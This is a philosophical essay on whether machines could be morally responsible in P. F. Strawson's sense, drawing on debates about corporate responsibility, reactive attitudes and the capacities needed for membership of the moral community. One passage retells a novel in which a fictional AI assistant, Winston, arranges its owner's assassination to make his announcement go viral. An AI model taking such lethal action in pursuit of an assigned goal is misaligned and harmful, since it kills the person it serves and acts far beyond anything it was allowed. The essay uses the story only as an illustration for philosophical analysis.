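# Strawsonian machine compatibilism: could a machine be morally responsible as a member of the moral community?

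## What the position claims and what it takes from Strawson

Strawsonian machine compatibilism is the view that a machine could be morally responsible for what it does, even if its program and inputs fix every step it takes. It extends to machines an argument that the philosopher P. F. Strawson made about human beings in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). Strawson held that to be responsible is to be an appropriate target of attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, and that nobody stops being an appropriate target merely because their actions have causes. If he is right about people, a machine should not be ruled out merely because it has a program. Whether it is responsible would depend on whether it has the capacities that make it appropriate to resent, thank or argue with an ordinary adult.

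Strawsonian machine compatibilism is a family of views. Its proponents disagree about which capacities matter for moral responsibility, whether these include feelings, and how close any actual machine comes to qualifying.

### The quarrel about determinism

Determinism is usually defined as the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, including human choices. If it is true, a woman who broke a promise yesterday was always going to break it, given the state of the world beforehand. Blaming her can then seem as unfair as blaming a stone for falling. Rajabova (2023), in *Criticising Strawson's Compatibilism*, describes the traditional responses. Determinists, as she uses the word, accept the thesis and give up free will and moral responsibility. Libertarians keep free will and responsibility and reject determinism. Compatibilists hold that an agent can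 be morally responsible even if determinism is true.

Strawson calls people "optimists" if they think blame and punishment would still be justified if determinism were true, and "pessimists" if they think they would not. The optimists he had in mind defended these practices by their results, arguing that condemning and punishing people regulates behaviour in desirable ways whether or not determinism is true. The only freedom this defence needs is the absence of such things as compulsion and insanity, which would stop the practices from working. The pessimist rejects this defence, and Strawson thinks he has good reason to. A punishment is just only if the person deserves it, and its usefulness is "not even the right sort of basis" for saying that he does. But the pessimist then bases desert on a special freedom that determinism would rule out, and Strawson doubts that anyone has explained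 what this freedom is or how it would make blame just. He wants the optimist to restore the human attitudes that his account left out, and the pessimist to give up the metaphysics in return.

Strawson also admits on the first page that he does not know what the thesis of determinism is. His argument requires only that, if determinism is true, some sense of "determined" applies to all behaviour, sane or insane.

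### Resentment and the quality of will

Strawson begins with what people feel in their ordinary dealings with each other. If a man treads on someone's hand by accident while trying to help, it may hurt just as much as if he did it out of contempt, but the injured person will normally feel a resentment in the second case that he does not feel in the first. Similarly, people are grateful for a benefit that someone meant to give them, but not for one that was a lucky side effect of his plans. People are responding here to quality of will, meaning the regard or disregard for others that an action expresses. Sometimes, as in a deliberate insult, the offender's attitude is nearly the whole injury. Reactive attitudes are the feelings, such as resentment, indignation, gratitude and guilt, with which people respond to the good will, ill will or indifference an agent shows.

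These feelings involve a demand for some degree of good will from the people we deal with, in forms that vary with the relationship. Strawson identifies the demand with the readiness to feel: "The making of the demand is the proneness to such attitudes." Later philosophers have developed this idea by treating blame as moral address, a demand made to someone who can understand and answer it. In *Agency and Resentment*, Bingle (2016) finds a reading of this kind in Gary Watson and R. Jay Wallace, and doubts that it was Strawson's own.

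People in three positions express the same demand. The injured party feels resentment, a bystander feels indignation on the victim's behalf, and the offender ideally feels guilt or remorse. Strawson thinks indignation can be called "moral" because it involves this capacity to feel for others. He also thinks the three attitudes are connected. He finds it barely conceivable that someone could demand regard for himself and never for anyone else, and such a person would be a kind of moral solipsist.

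In this debate, the moral community means those whom others can hold responsible and who can hold others responsible in turn. A candidate for membership must therefore do more than attract anger. It must also be able to resent and feel guilt, or at least have something that serves the same function, and much of the later dispute about machines concerns such substitutes. Strawson left no strict test. When the philosopher Jonathan Bennett tried to define more tightly what makes an attitude reactive, Strawson replied that it did not seem to him to matter if no strict definition was possible, as Bennett reports in *Accountability*.

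### Excuses and exemptions

Strawson divides the reasons for not resenting an injury into two groups, and the argument about machines depends heavily on the difference between them.

An excuse is a fact showing that a normally responsible agent expressed no ill will on this occasion. Strawson's examples are pleas made on someone's behalf, such as "He didn't know", "He was pushed" and "They left him no alternative". Someone who offers such a plea doesn't challenge the agent's standing as a responsible person, but asks the injured person to see the injury as consistent with the agent's having all the regard for others that one could ask of him. Strawson treats giving and accepting excuses as a normal part of relationships between responsible people, because things go wrong and situations are complicated.

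An exemption is a fact showing that an agent is not a proper target of reactive attitudes at all, either for a time or in general. In some of Strawson's examples, the circumstances are abnormal. People say "He wasn't himself", or that he has been under great strain or was acting under post-hypnotic suggestion. In the cases that interest Strawson more, the agent is not ordinary, though the circumstances may be. People say "He's only a child" or "He's a hopeless schizophrenic", or that someone has systematically perverted his mind or his behaviour is purely compulsive. These pleas change how one sees the agent, and to the extent that one sees him this way, Strawson writes, one does not see him as a member of the moral community.

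Strawson distinguishes two ways of dealing with people. We take the participant stance when we treat someone as a party to a relationship, whom we can resent, thank or argue with. We take the objective attitude when we see someone as a thing to be managed, treated or trained. This attitude can include fear, pity and some kinds of love, but not reactive attitudes such as resentment, gratitude and forgiveness. If your attitude towards someone is wholly objective, Strawson says, "though you may fight him, you cannot quarrel with him", and you can negotiate with him but not reason with him. We can also take the objective attitude towards normal adults, as a refuge from the strains of involvement, as an aid to policy or out of curiosity, but he thinks we cannot keep it up for long.

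Strawson warned that the contrast was crude, and he softened it with two examples. Parents of a young child alternate between managing the child and treating it as someone who can answer for what it does, and they gradually shift towards the second. A psychoanalyst suspends ordinary moral attitudes towards a patient in order to make the suspension unnecessary. In *Revisiting Response-Dependent Responsibility*, Carty (2025) builds on these passages to argue that children are partly responsible agents whose responsibility grows by degrees, and that human emotions are fine-grained enough to reflect this. If membership comes by degrees for children, the framework does not require a machine to be either a full member or a mere object.

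The list of exempt people is dated, and not only in its vocabulary. Biopolitical Philosophy's *Strawsonian Responsibility and the Capacities Criterion* (2025), the script of a conference talk, criticizes the list's underlying assumption that adult neurotypical humans are the only responsible agents, or at least the standard ones. Loosening that standard might make room for unfamiliar agents such as machines, but the case for machine responsibility also relies on the idea that capacities decide who is exempt, so it would share any flaws in that idea.

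### Why determinism is supposed to leave all this standing

Strawson considers whether determinism could do in every case what excuses and exemptions do in particular cases, and he begins with excuses. Determinism would excuse everyone only if it implied that everyone who ever caused an injury didn't know they were doing so, or had acceptable and overriding reasons, or something similar. It doesn't imply this. Strawson remarks that a world where everyone had such an excuse would be one of universal goodwill, which is quite different from universal determinism.

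Strawson's first answer about exemptions is that people set the exempt apart because they are abnormal, and abnormality cannot be the universal condition. He concedes that this may seem too easy, and as it stands it is. A deluded man is set apart because he has lost touch with the real world, and everybody could do that without contradiction. Later in the lecture, Strawson gives a better version. People actually suspend their attitudes toward someone because he does not know what he is doing, lives in a world of delusion, or lacks a moral sense, and no thesis of determinism that might be true implies that any of these holds of everyone.

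The remaining possibility is that accepting determinism should lead people to take the objective attitude towards everyone, including normal adults. Strawson replies that this is practically inconceivable for human beings, whose commitment to ordinary relationships is too deep for a theoretical conviction to end. He adds that when people do take the objective attitude, they do it for particular reasons, such as the agent's incapacity or their own need for distance, and never because they think the behaviour was determined. He thinks that asking whether it would be rational to give up the reactive attitudes if determinism were true misunderstands how deep the commitment goes. Even if people could choose, he argues, they could do so rationally only by weighing the gains and losses to human life, and the truth of determinism has no bearing on those.

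Strawson illustrates this with a growing child, who becomes responsible gradually. He says it would be grotesque to describe the child's behaviour as determined at first and then patchily becoming undetermined. Since growing up is a matter of degree and determinism is not, what the child gains in becoming responsible cannot be freedom from determination.

Interpreters disagree about how Strawson's argument works. Hieronymi (2020), in *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, describes two common readings. On the first, people are incapable of abandoning the attitudes wholesale. On the second, one cannot justify or criticise a whole practice with notions that the practice itself creates. She rejects both because neither would lead a reader to expect Strawson to accuse his opponent of a kind of contradiction, which he does twice. The first reading does have some support in Strawson's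 later book *Skepticism and Naturalism*. In a passage that McKenna and Russell quote, he says that a natural commitment to social existence brings with it a natural commitment to the whole web of moral attitudes.

The choice of reading makes a large difference for machines. If the argument rests on people's inability to treat all other people as objects, it gives little support for holding machines responsible, because people easily treat machines as objects every day. The claim about reasons, that people exempt someone because of an incapacity and not because of determinism, does apply to machines. A machine without that incapacity would then have a case for equal treatment, regardless of what people found natural.

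Rajabova makes two objections to Strawson, and both bear on machines. She first compares three deaths of a child: one by drowning in the sea, one by a dog's attack, and one at a human being's hands. The mother's grief and anger may be the same each time, yet only the third death raises a question of moral responsibility, so the emotion cannot justify ascribing it. That requires a judgement that there was agency, intention and sufficient understanding. This is true, but it counts against a cruder view than Strawson's. He ties responsibility to the appropriateness of resentment, and his excuses and exemptions exclude much the same cases as Rajabova's criteria. Her second objection is harder to dismiss. Viewers of a film hate the villain until they remember that the actor is following a script, and then the hatred stops. In the same way, she argues, people blame each other only because they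 see each other as free sources of what they do. The example suits a critic of machine responsibility very well, since a program looks a good deal like a script. But it has another explanation. The actor bears no ill will towards anyone on the set, and remembering this would end the viewer's resentment even if nobody had written the lines in advance.

### Prasad's objection and the later Strawson

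The argument has a gap, which Strawson eventually acknowledged. De Mesel (2022) recounts this in *Taking the Straight Path*; most of the literature had overlooked it. In 1995 the philosopher Rajendra Prasad set out the reasoning formally. If we call anything that makes reactive attitudes inappropriate an inhibitor, and take the inhibitors to be the ones Strawson lists (the excuses and the two kinds of exemption), the argument is as follows.

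- If an inhibitor is present, reactive attitudes are inappropriate.
- Determinism does not imply that an inhibitor is present.
- So determinism does not imply that reactive attitudes are inappropriate.

The conclusion does not follow, because determinism might make the attitudes inappropriate directly, without producing any of the listed inhibitors. Prasad compared this to a bullet, which can kill game without emitting a second missile. The argument can be made valid by adding the premise that reactive attitudes are inappropriate only if one of the listed inhibitors is present. But that premise assumes that nothing else, including determinism, could be an inhibitor, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

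John Martin Fischer raised a related complaint in 2014. He doubted a claim that Prasad was willing to grant, that determinism does not bring the listed inhibitors with it. One of Strawson's excuses is "He couldn't help it", and if determinism means that nobody can ever do otherwise, then perhaps nobody can ever help it. Strawson would need to show that the phrase has a sense in which determinism does not make it true of everyone. Fischer thinks it has one. He distinguishes the freedom to do otherwise, which determinism threatens, from acting freely in the sense that responsibility requires, which he thinks determinism does not threaten. Acting freely in this sense requires that the action come from a mechanism that is the agent's own and that responds to reasons.

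In a two-page reply, Strawson conceded that Prasad "shows conclusively" that the argument is either invalid or question-begging. De Mesel knows of no other place where Strawson withdrew a claim made in the 1962 lecture. Strawson then took what Prasad had called the straight path and said directly what freedom and responsibility require. The agent must not have acted under overwhelming compulsion, external or internal, and must have had the opportunity and the material and mental resources to do otherwise. Ideally, the agent also knew what he was doing, was aware of other possibilities, and chose in light of his beliefs and attitudes, including moral attitudes. Strawson saw nothing in these conditions that denies that every event has a cause. He was content if this meant he had "dwindled into a mere compatibilist", in the company of Hume.

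The later Strawson accepts that a responsible agent must have been able to do otherwise, but he interprets this modestly. To say that a man could easily have helped is to deny specific kinds of obstacles, such as a lack of strength or money, without denying that his failure to help had any cause. If someone answers that it was not in the man's nature to help, Strawson thinks this reinforces the condemnation.

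Resentment and gratitude do not appear in the list of conditions. De Mesel suggests that Strawson was answering two questions. The list says how the concept of responsibility operates, while the reactive attitudes explain why human beings have the concept. They care about the quality of will in other people's conduct and need to express that concern. This also provides a replacement for the argument that failed. Conditions such as knowledge and freedom from compulsion matter to responsibility because they matter to the quality of an agent's will. Anyone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility must therefore be prepared to say that it rules out good and ill will too, so that there would be no real difference between treading on a hand by accident and doing it from malice. De Mesel thinks that is much harder to believe, and he seems right. The replacement is still not a proof. As he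 acknowledges, critics can try to dispute the link between quality of will and responsibility, and a view so close to classical compatibilism faces the standard objections to it, such as Peter van Inwagen's Consequence Argument against reconciling determinism with the ability to do otherwise.

### The argument for machines

With these materials one can set out the machine argument in five steps.

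1. To be morally responsible is to be an appropriate target of reactive attitudes.
2. An agent is an appropriate target of them unless it has an excuse or is exempt.
3. Exemption turns on lacking the capacities for ordinary interpersonal relationships. It does not turn on being determined or on being artificial.
4. A machine could have those capacities.
5. So a machine could be morally responsible.

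Carty reports that many philosophers of responsibility accept a version of premise 1, called "Strawson's Thesis": someone is responsible for a wrong act if and only if he is an appropriate target of reactive attitudes regarding that act. They disagree about which half explains the other. Response-dependence is the view that an agent is responsible because it is an appropriate target of reactive attitudes. Its opponents say that the attitudes are appropriate because the agent is responsible. The five steps are compatible with either view, but a defender of premise 4 will look for different evidence depending on which view they accept.

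Prasad's objection also applies to premise 2, which assumes that only excuses and exemptions can defeat responsibility. Prasad said Strawson was not entitled to that assumption. An opponent of machine responsibility can likewise grant that having a maker and a program is not on Strawson's list, but propose that it defeats responsibility in its own right. Pointing to the list again will not answer this. A defender can reply better by following De Mesel's repair and asking whether having a program would prevent a machine from ever showing good will, ill will or indifference. That shifts the burden of proof to some extent, but it also makes the whole case depend on whether machines can have a will of the relevant kind. Nobody seriously doubts that human beings have one.

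Strawson's text directly supports the first half of premise 3. He says that people take the objective attitude towards someone abnormal because they see him as incapacitated for ordinary relationships, and he denies that a belief in determinism has anything to do with it. The half about artificiality comes instead from Smith and Vickers (2021). In *Statistically responsible artificial intelligences*, they say that a machine with all the right capacities would differ from human beings only in being artificial and mechanical, "a bit of code", and that this difference does not seem morally important. They borrow Hieronymi's idea that the ordinary capacities of a community's actual members set the standard for which capacities are the right ones. But two of Strawson's own exemptions ought to worry a defender of the position. When a man acts under post-hypnotic suggestion, or someone has systematically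 perverted his mind, another person has given him his motives. Programming resembles that much more than it resembles determinism in general. Whether the resemblance is close enough to exempt a machine is a separate question from the one Strawson was trying to answer.

Most of the disagreement is about premise 4. None of Strawson's later conditions, as De Mesel lists them, mentions human biology, and some look easy enough for a machine to meet, such as having the resources and the opportunity to act differently. It is less clear whether a machine could know what it is doing and choose in the light of its own moral attitudes. Philosophers who think that knowledge and attitudes consist in how a system is organised and behaves will find the premise easy to accept, while those who think that they require consciousness or feeling will first want to know whether a machine could have those.

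The conclusion, step 5, is the possibility claim that some machine could belong to the moral community. The present-day claim, that some existing or soon expected machine does belong to it, needs further evidence about particular systems. Many writers accept the first claim and reject the second. Smith and Vickers hold that "strong AI", which behaves indistinguishably from normal agents and has an inner life, could be responsible if it had the right emotional capacities. They hold that "weak AI", which imitates human behaviour without any will behind it, could never be responsible. They added in 2021 that no strong AI existed. *Find the Gap* (2024) says that autonomous systems neither feel moral emotions nor respond to those of others, which is a Strawsonian reason to doubt the present-day claim. It also calls their machine components intrinsically incapable of doing either, which if true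 would count against the possibility claim as well, at least for machines of that sort. Intrinsic incapacity is much harder to establish than a lack in the systems of 2024.

Belonging to the moral community is also different from deserving moral concern, so an argument about whether people may resent a machine leaves open whether they may switch it off. Babies and dogs deserve a great deal of concern but are responsible for nothing. Something might also be responsible without deserving such concern. Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, argues that robots able to follow moral rules reliably could be responsible members of the community, but she denies that this alone would entitle them to the rights that other members have because they are sentient or are persons. She reports a similar view from Christian List, who thinks that some artificial systems could meet the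 conditions for responsibility while lacking the consciousness that would make them matter morally for their own sake.

An agent can be responsible in at least three senses. Attributability means that an act reflects the agent's character, answerability means that others can ask the agent for its reasons, and accountability means that they can blame or sanction it. Gogoshin describes a proposal by Daniel Tigard, who takes the distinction from David Shoemaker and suggests that an artificial agent might be responsible in one of these senses without being responsible in all of them. The five steps are controversial when they concern accountability, the sense that goes most naturally with resentment and indignation. Attributability is less controversial, since few people would object to saying that a cautious program's caution reflects what the program is like.

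### How the argument reached machines

Strawson did not discuss whether machines could be morally responsible. He speaks of human beings throughout his lecture, and he extends the moral demand for good will to "all men". Later writers applied his ideas to machines, but for a long time there was very little such work. Smith and Vickers found only two forerunners. One was Andreas Matthias, who used a Strawsonian framework in 2004 to ask whether programmers are accountable for what their learning systems do. He concluded that in some cases nobody is, and called this a responsibility gap. The other was Laura Cromzigt, an undergraduate at Utrecht University.

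Cromzigt's thesis survives in a short conference summary, *Strawson's take on responsibility applied to AI* (2016), where she writes that nobody had yet published research on Strawson's conception of responsibility and AI. Matthias's paper is a partial exception, although his question was about the programmers. Cromzigt starts from theories that make responsibility depend on independent conditions, such as Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees's, which requires that the agent acted autonomously and intentionally, that the action helped cause the outcome, and that the agent had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. She argues that nobody can establish whether an AI meets the first condition, and that nobody can establish it for human beings either, because determinism might be true. Yet people hold each other responsible, and on Strawson's view they are right to. So she proposes asking whether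 people would accept an AI as one of them, as a kind of Turing test for membership of the moral community. She tentatively answers that acceptance depends on whether people see the system as a complex agent that has intentions and can learn from praise and blame. She leaves the question of what acceptance would take in practice to psychologists and sociologists.

Cromzigt's paper is ingenious, but it relies on Strawson's 1962 account, read as saying that our practice of holding one another responsible is enough to settle who is responsible. Strawson's 1995 reply to Prasad makes that reading hard to sustain. There he offers conditions of his own, which overlap with the ones Cromzigt hoped to avoid: that the agent knew what he was doing, had the opportunity to do otherwise, and chose. He rejects the further demand, which Cromzigt builds into autonomy, that the agent be the uncaused source of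 its own considerations. No human being could meet that demand, so a Strawsonian need not impose it on machines. But a machine would still have to meet the ordinary conditions, and acceptance by the community does not satisfy them.

A literature on the subject formed in 2021, when Smith and Vickers, Gogoshin, List and Tigard all published on it. List starts from conditions that any responsible agent must meet and asks whether an artificial system could meet them, whereas the others start from human practices of praise and blame. Smith and Vickers think those practices require a real will and emotions, while Gogoshin thinks they require only reliable conduct. *Reactive Attitudes in Human-AI Encounters* (de Ruiter 2026) surveys later work, in which the disagreement continues. Gregory Antill argues that resentment of an AI agent can be justified if the agent's values, goals and behaviour cohere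 in the right way. Dong An argues that AI can take part in the exchange of reactive attitudes if emotion is understood functionally. According to de Ruiter, Tigard thinks AI is exempt because it cannot display good or ill will. This is consistent with his allowing that AI can be responsible in some other sense. It also locates the obstacle in the machine's will rather than its physical construction, as Strawson's argument would suggest.

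## The corporation as a non-human target of blame

People already blame some things that are not human beings. When the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing eleven workers and starting a massive oil spill, many people were angry with the oil company BP itself as well as with its executives. If anger at a company can be appropriate, then a responsible agent need not be an individual human, and a machine would not be excluded from the moral community just because it isn't one. However, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility*, methodological individualists question whether a group can be a moral agent distinct from its members.

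### Tollefsen's two tests

Tollefsen (2003), in *Participant reactive attitudes and collective responsibility*, extended Strawson's framework to groups. She addressed whether a group is an agent or a person indirectly, by starting from the attitudes people actually have. Smith and Vickers recount her example of the tobacco companies, which routinely lied about the harm cigarettes do. People who blame these companies are blaming more than their chief executives. People can also blame a congressional caucus for how it voted, a single representative for her own vote, or both, which suggests that they can distinguish the group from the individual.

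People might have these attitudes without being right to have them, so Tollefsen proposes two tests. The group's behaviour must show ill will, and the group must be capable of moral address, meaning that it can understand a demand and answer it. To pass the first test, a group needs intentions and attitudes of its own. Many philosophers accept that groups can have intentions, and Margaret Gilbert argues that they can also have reactive attitudes, which may differ from those of their members.

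The second test requires normative competence, the ability to appreciate normative considerations, find out the relevant facts and deliberate effectively. Tollefsen argues that groups have this ability because they deliberate as groups. Members gather information and voice opinions, but the group collects more information than any one of them and makes the decision. A sceptic could reply that people can reason with a company only because it contains people they can reason with. Tollefsen answers that this objection overlooks how roles and lines of authority turn individual actions into collective ones, according to Hormio's *Collective Agents as Moral Actors* (2024).

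Her argument explains some parts of normative competence better than others. A committee can pool facts and weigh options, but it is harder to say whether the committee itself appreciates that lying about cancer is wrong or only its members do.

According to Smith and Vickers, David Silver took a different approach in 2005, holding that people have a distinct set of "corporate reactive attitudes" towards groups and that the justification for these attitudes is internal to the attitudes themselves. Anger at a tobacco company would then have its own standards, and nobody would have to show that the company meets the standards for resenting a person. CEME's *‘Corporations and Persons’ by David Silver*, a review of his later book, reports that he denies we have theoretical intuitions that directly show what moral responsibility is. On that view, the attitudes would have no independent standard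 to meet.

Extending Silver's view to machines would require a separate set of attitudes towards AI. Smith and Vickers see no intuitive reason to think people have one, and whether attitudes towards AI are appropriate is, they note, the very question at issue. People may yet develop such attitudes, but the approach would then make responsibility too easy to acquire, since a community that resented the weather according to well-established rules would also seem to be justified.

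### How a company can do what none of its directors wants

Anyone who blames a company itself needs a reason to think there is something to blame besides the people in it. The best-known reason comes from Christian List and Philip Pettit's argument, which Shoemaker (2019) sets out in *Blameworthy but Unblamable*.

Suppose three directors must decide whether to keep drilling a well. They agree that the company should drill only if the well is sound, the emergency valve works, and a delay would be expensive. Each director doubts a different one of these claims, so all three oppose drilling. Yet each claim has a two-to-one majority. If the board votes on each claim separately and acts on the results, the company will drill.

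The directors could avoid this by voting directly on whether to drill. But the company might then accept all three claims and reject the conclusion that follows from them, and its decisions would be inconsistent over time. List and Pettit think that a group with a mission and a public reputation is under strong pressure to let the premises it accepts determine its conclusions. Once it does, it has judgements and intentions that are not simply those of its members.

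Shoemaker calls this a "pure case" when the resulting act is wrong and no individual is to blame for it. Such cases may be rare. Hormio points out that members with enough influence could have challenged the outcome or revised the voting rules, though she acknowledges that they sometimes lack the information or the power. The argument requires only that pure cases are possible.

### Guilt at Acme

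A company that makes decisions may still be unable to exchange reactive attitudes with others. According to Shoemaker, Michael McKenna argues that an agent must be capable of resentment before others can properly resent it. The same emotional capacity allows it to understand what people demand of it when they are angry. McKenna is extremely sceptical that companies have this capacity.

Björnsson and Hess (2017) reply to this kind of doubt in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?* by asking what guilt does for a moral agent and whether anything in a company could do the same. A person who feels guilty believes that she is to blame for something bad and keeps her attention on it. She is sad, perhaps angry with herself, and ready to submit to others. She accepts harsh treatment, compensates the victims and tries to change. She does these things at least partly because she was at fault, and not because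 they will serve her interests.

Their example is an imaginary chemical manufacturer called Acme. A competitor accuses Acme of polluting a river, a preliminary investigation supports the charge, and the board votes to adopt the position that Acme is responsible. Acme then reprimands the managers who designed the production line, hires a consultant to find out what went wrong, donates to environmental causes and starts working towards a cleanup. It may do this because its policy is to make amends when it has done harm, even at some cost. Its employees may privately think the accusation is false, but they carry out the policy anyway, just as they would a plan to sell a product they disliked.

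Björnsson and Hess conclude that Acme has a "moral equivalent" of guilt, but they do not claim that it feels anything. They answer the objection that guilt has to hurt by arguing that pain matters here because it is disruptive and unwelcome. A company trying to change its values, they say, also faces something disruptive and unwelcome, because it has to fight its own habits and earlier commitments. They also respond to Tollefsen's 2008 worry that companies cannot care about others. They argue that the caring required for responsibility consists in noticing what matters morally, responding to it for non-strategic reasons and correcting oneself after a failure.

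Their main claim is that if this kind of argument shows that companies can have something equivalent to beliefs and desires, it also shows that companies can have something equivalent to guilt. They acknowledge that some readers will take this as a reason to reject the whole approach. Near the end, they also ask at what point machines that learn and make decisions would become moral agents.

Hormio thinks the Acme story is too mechanical. In her view, an apology is not real if it follows automatically from an old decision to look green and no employee feels any guilt. She compares it to a robot dealing with workplace bullying. She also says that agency cannot be "predetermined", which a compatibilist will not accept. But part of her objection does not depend on that claim. New forms of wrong keep appearing, such as new kinds of cyberbullying, and no policy written in advance can list them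 all, so an agent has to recognise them when they come up. This is an objection to inflexibility, and a deterministic system could be flexible.

### Blameworthy but unblamable

Shoemaker grants Björnsson and Hess that companies can have an equivalent of guilt, but argues that they lack remorse. He looks at what makes people stop being angry. If you break a promise to help me move house, you might admit your fault, apologise, or compensate me, but psychologists find that sincere remorse is by far the best predictor of forgiveness. Shoemaker understands remorse as seeing what you did from the victim's side, feeling some of their pain, and going over it again and again. He thinks an angry person demands this acknowledgement, and that it makes no sense to demand it of companies because they can't give it.

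The paradox in Shoemaker's title is that a company can make decisions for which it seems blameworthy, yet it does not seem to be something one can blame. Shoemaker resolves this by distinguishing kinds of responsibility. In the sense of answerability, a company is both blameworthy and blamable, because it can weigh reasons, explain its decisions and revise its policies. People can therefore criticise it and protest. In the sense of accountability, which is associated with anger, it is neither blameworthy nor blamable. Sepinwall argues similarly but reaches a stricter conclusion, that a corporation may be a moral agent and still never be blameworthy in its own right, because only a being with feelings can experience guilt.

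Björnsson puts a difficult case to Shoemaker. Suppose BP wrote to everyone it had harmed, showed that it understood their outrage, investigated itself with outside experts, and met regularly to review its progress and past mistakes, and that none of this was a tactic. Many people would stop being angry. Shoemaker answers that these are only decisions and actions. In human beings they are signs of the remorse that the victim is looking for, but someone who wondered whether BP was sincere would have nothing to find out beyond them.

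This last claim is open to challenge. *Corporate Sincerity*, a 2025 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, proposes that a company is sincere when the values it professes guide what it says or does. An investigator could look for evidence of that in budgets and internal decisions. Shoemaker concedes that sincerity may matter more than the feeling of remorse. He suggests that a company could install a commitment device, a costly response that starts automatically whenever the company does wrong, regardless of the effect on short-term profits. He thinks a costly enough device could make a company accountable to some extent, but that no company is accountable now.

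The evidence about forgiveness concerns what people want from other human beings. It doesn't by itself show that anger is out of place wherever remorse is impossible, and the people in Björnsson's example would probably reject that claim. Shoemaker can assume that a company feels nothing of its own, but whether a machine could feel anything is disputed. His conclusion therefore applies only to machines that feel nothing, and even those might be answerable.

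### From companies to machines

List made the comparison between groups and AI directly in 2021. As Gogoshin reports his view, an entity is responsible if it meets three conditions:

- **Moral agency:** it can make normative judgements about its choices and respond to them correctly.
- **Knowledge:** it can obtain the information those judgements require.
- **Control:** it has enough control to choose between its options.

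A company can meet the first condition through compliance departments and ethics committees. List infers that an artificial system could plausibly have some component that does the same job. Whether a given system meets the conditions is an empirical matter, and he sees no reason to rule out in advance that one could.

The conditions resemble three that List and Pettit proposed for groups in 2011. *Beyond Personhood* (Dai 2024) applies List and Pettit's conditions to language models and doubts that models meet the one about control. A model might correctly judge that one action is better than another and still be unable to take the better one. This is a difficulty for a system that only produces text, but less of one for a system that can act on its judgements.

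A more basic difficulty is that none of List's conditions mentions emotion. Someone who agrees with McKenna or Sepinwall will say that List has shown only that companies and machines could share some of what responsibility requires. Others question whether the corporate case shows that even companies are responsible. *Responsibility Unincorporated* defends the view that we can be justified in blaming corporations as responsible agents although they are not morally responsible for anything. If that view is right, justified blame is not enough for responsibility, and the first step of the machine argument fails.

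Smith and Vickers seem inconsistent about what the precedent shows. In their introduction, they write that Strawsonian accounts of corporate responsibility "may license the inclusion of certain AI" in the moral community. Later they say they will show that these accounts "do not license" it. The passage that follows largely reconciles the two statements. They apply Tollefsen's tests and find no evidence that any system of their day passes. They say existing systems show no will at all. Those systems can gather and sort information, and perhaps deliberate in some sense, but it is not clear that they do so out of respect for normative considerations. Smith and Vickers then discuss what an AI would need to pass something like these tests, which they think includes a real will.

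The first statement therefore supports the possibility claim, since Tollefsen's tests do not require a candidate to be an individual human being. The second rejects the present-day claim as it stood in 2021. Its wording is broader than its argument, which shows only that a machine must pass the tests itself and cannot qualify for the moral community on the corporate precedent alone.

### The people inside the company

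The most serious difference between companies and machines is that the people who staff a company already belong to the moral community. Knudsen (2025), in *Groups and Second-Person Competence*, observes that groups can exercise their capacities only through their members' capacities, as when a country wages war by having its soldiers fire their guns. Hormio concludes that a collective with no moral agents among its members could not take moral positions of its own.

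Collins uses the same fact to explain why people blame companies and not robots. In *I, Volkswagen* (2022), she notes that philosophers who defend the blameworthiness of groups tend to treat groups as something like complicated robots, which is puzzling because nobody holds robots blameworthy. She argues that blameworthiness requires moral self-awareness, which robots lack and groups have through the people who constitute them.

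Björnsson and Hess have a partial answer. A person's decisions also depend on events inside her that she doesn't decide, and she is still in control as long as her own commitments shape them. They think the same can be true of a company and its employees. But employees do more for Acme than brain cells do for a person. Björnsson and Hess suggest that Acme can keep its attention on moral matters by hiring people with a good practical understanding of responsibility and guilt, which means Acme relies on an understanding its employees already have.

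Suppose Acme replaced its employees one at a time with programs until no humans were left. On Björnsson and Hess's account, it would remain responsible as long as the programs did all the same work. On Hormio's account, it would stop being responsible when the last moral agent left, if not before. The corporate precedent cannot settle this disagreement, because every actual company has people in it. Hormio suggests that AI might take moral positions of its own as it becomes more sophisticated. A machine has no members who could respond to new moral concerns on its behalf, so it would need that ability itself.

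A machine's designers cannot supply judgement for it as employees do for a company. Employees are part of the company and use their judgement when it acts. Designers may have put a great deal of moral understanding into a machine, but they are usually not there when it meets a case they did not foresee.

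## The fictional assistant Winston and the demand for a real will

Winston, the AI assistant in Dan Brown's novel *Origin* (2017), belongs to Edmund Kirsch, a technology billionaire with a major announcement to make. Winston works out that the most efficient way to make the announcement go viral is to have Kirsch assassinated live online. It plans the killing and sets it in motion, and a religious fundamentalist carries it out. Smith and Vickers, who open their 2021 paper with this story, say that Winston lacks ordinary human capacities such as empathy and so cannot comprehend the moral implications of its plan. Winston also has no employees whose moral understanding it could draw on.

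Their paper, which requires a responsible machine to have a real will and real emotions, is the most explicit statement of Strawsonian machine compatibilism.

### The capacities of ordinary members

Smith and Vickers start from human practice because a responsible machine would be joining a moral community that already exists. Its members have to understand each other's blame, which would be difficult if one theory of responsibility covered people and an unrelated one covered machines. They add that a theory designed for machines, with no role for reactive attitudes, would beg the question, because it would be needed only if machines could be responsible and would never have those attitudes. The moral community has expanded before, but they think this happened because people realised that others already met the standard, not because the standard changed.

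They use Hieronymi's 2020 book to define the standard. She argues that when Strawson speaks of people incapacitated for ordinary relationships, "ordinary" means statistically ordinary. A community's demands adjust to what its members can typically manage, so the capacities that matter are the ones they typically have.

Hieronymi (2024), in *Strawson’s Ethical Naturalism*, illustrates this with drunkenness. People often make allowances for a drunk friend. But if everyone naturally had only the memory, attention and self-control of someone fairly drunk, people would not expect anyone to remember requests reliably, and an outburst that now seems rude would be unremarkable. They would therefore not spend their lives making allowances for each other.

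The example also strengthens Strawson's remark that abnormality cannot be the universal condition, which seemed too easy. On Hieronymi's account, a limitation shared by everyone would change what people demand of each other, so they would have no demand to suspend. This argument works better for weak memories than for delusions too severe for any society to survive, but such delusions would also end any practice of blame.

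Smith and Vickers hold that a full member of the moral community has three core capacities: to have reactive attitudes, to see other people's reactive attitudes as demands for a certain kind of treatment or regard, and to respond to them. Suppose a man takes credit for a colleague's work and she resents it. He sees that her anger is a complaint about how he treated her, and he apologises or argues that he deserved the credit. A creature that lacks any of these capacities cannot take part in such an exchange, and Smith and Vickers hold that it is exempt.

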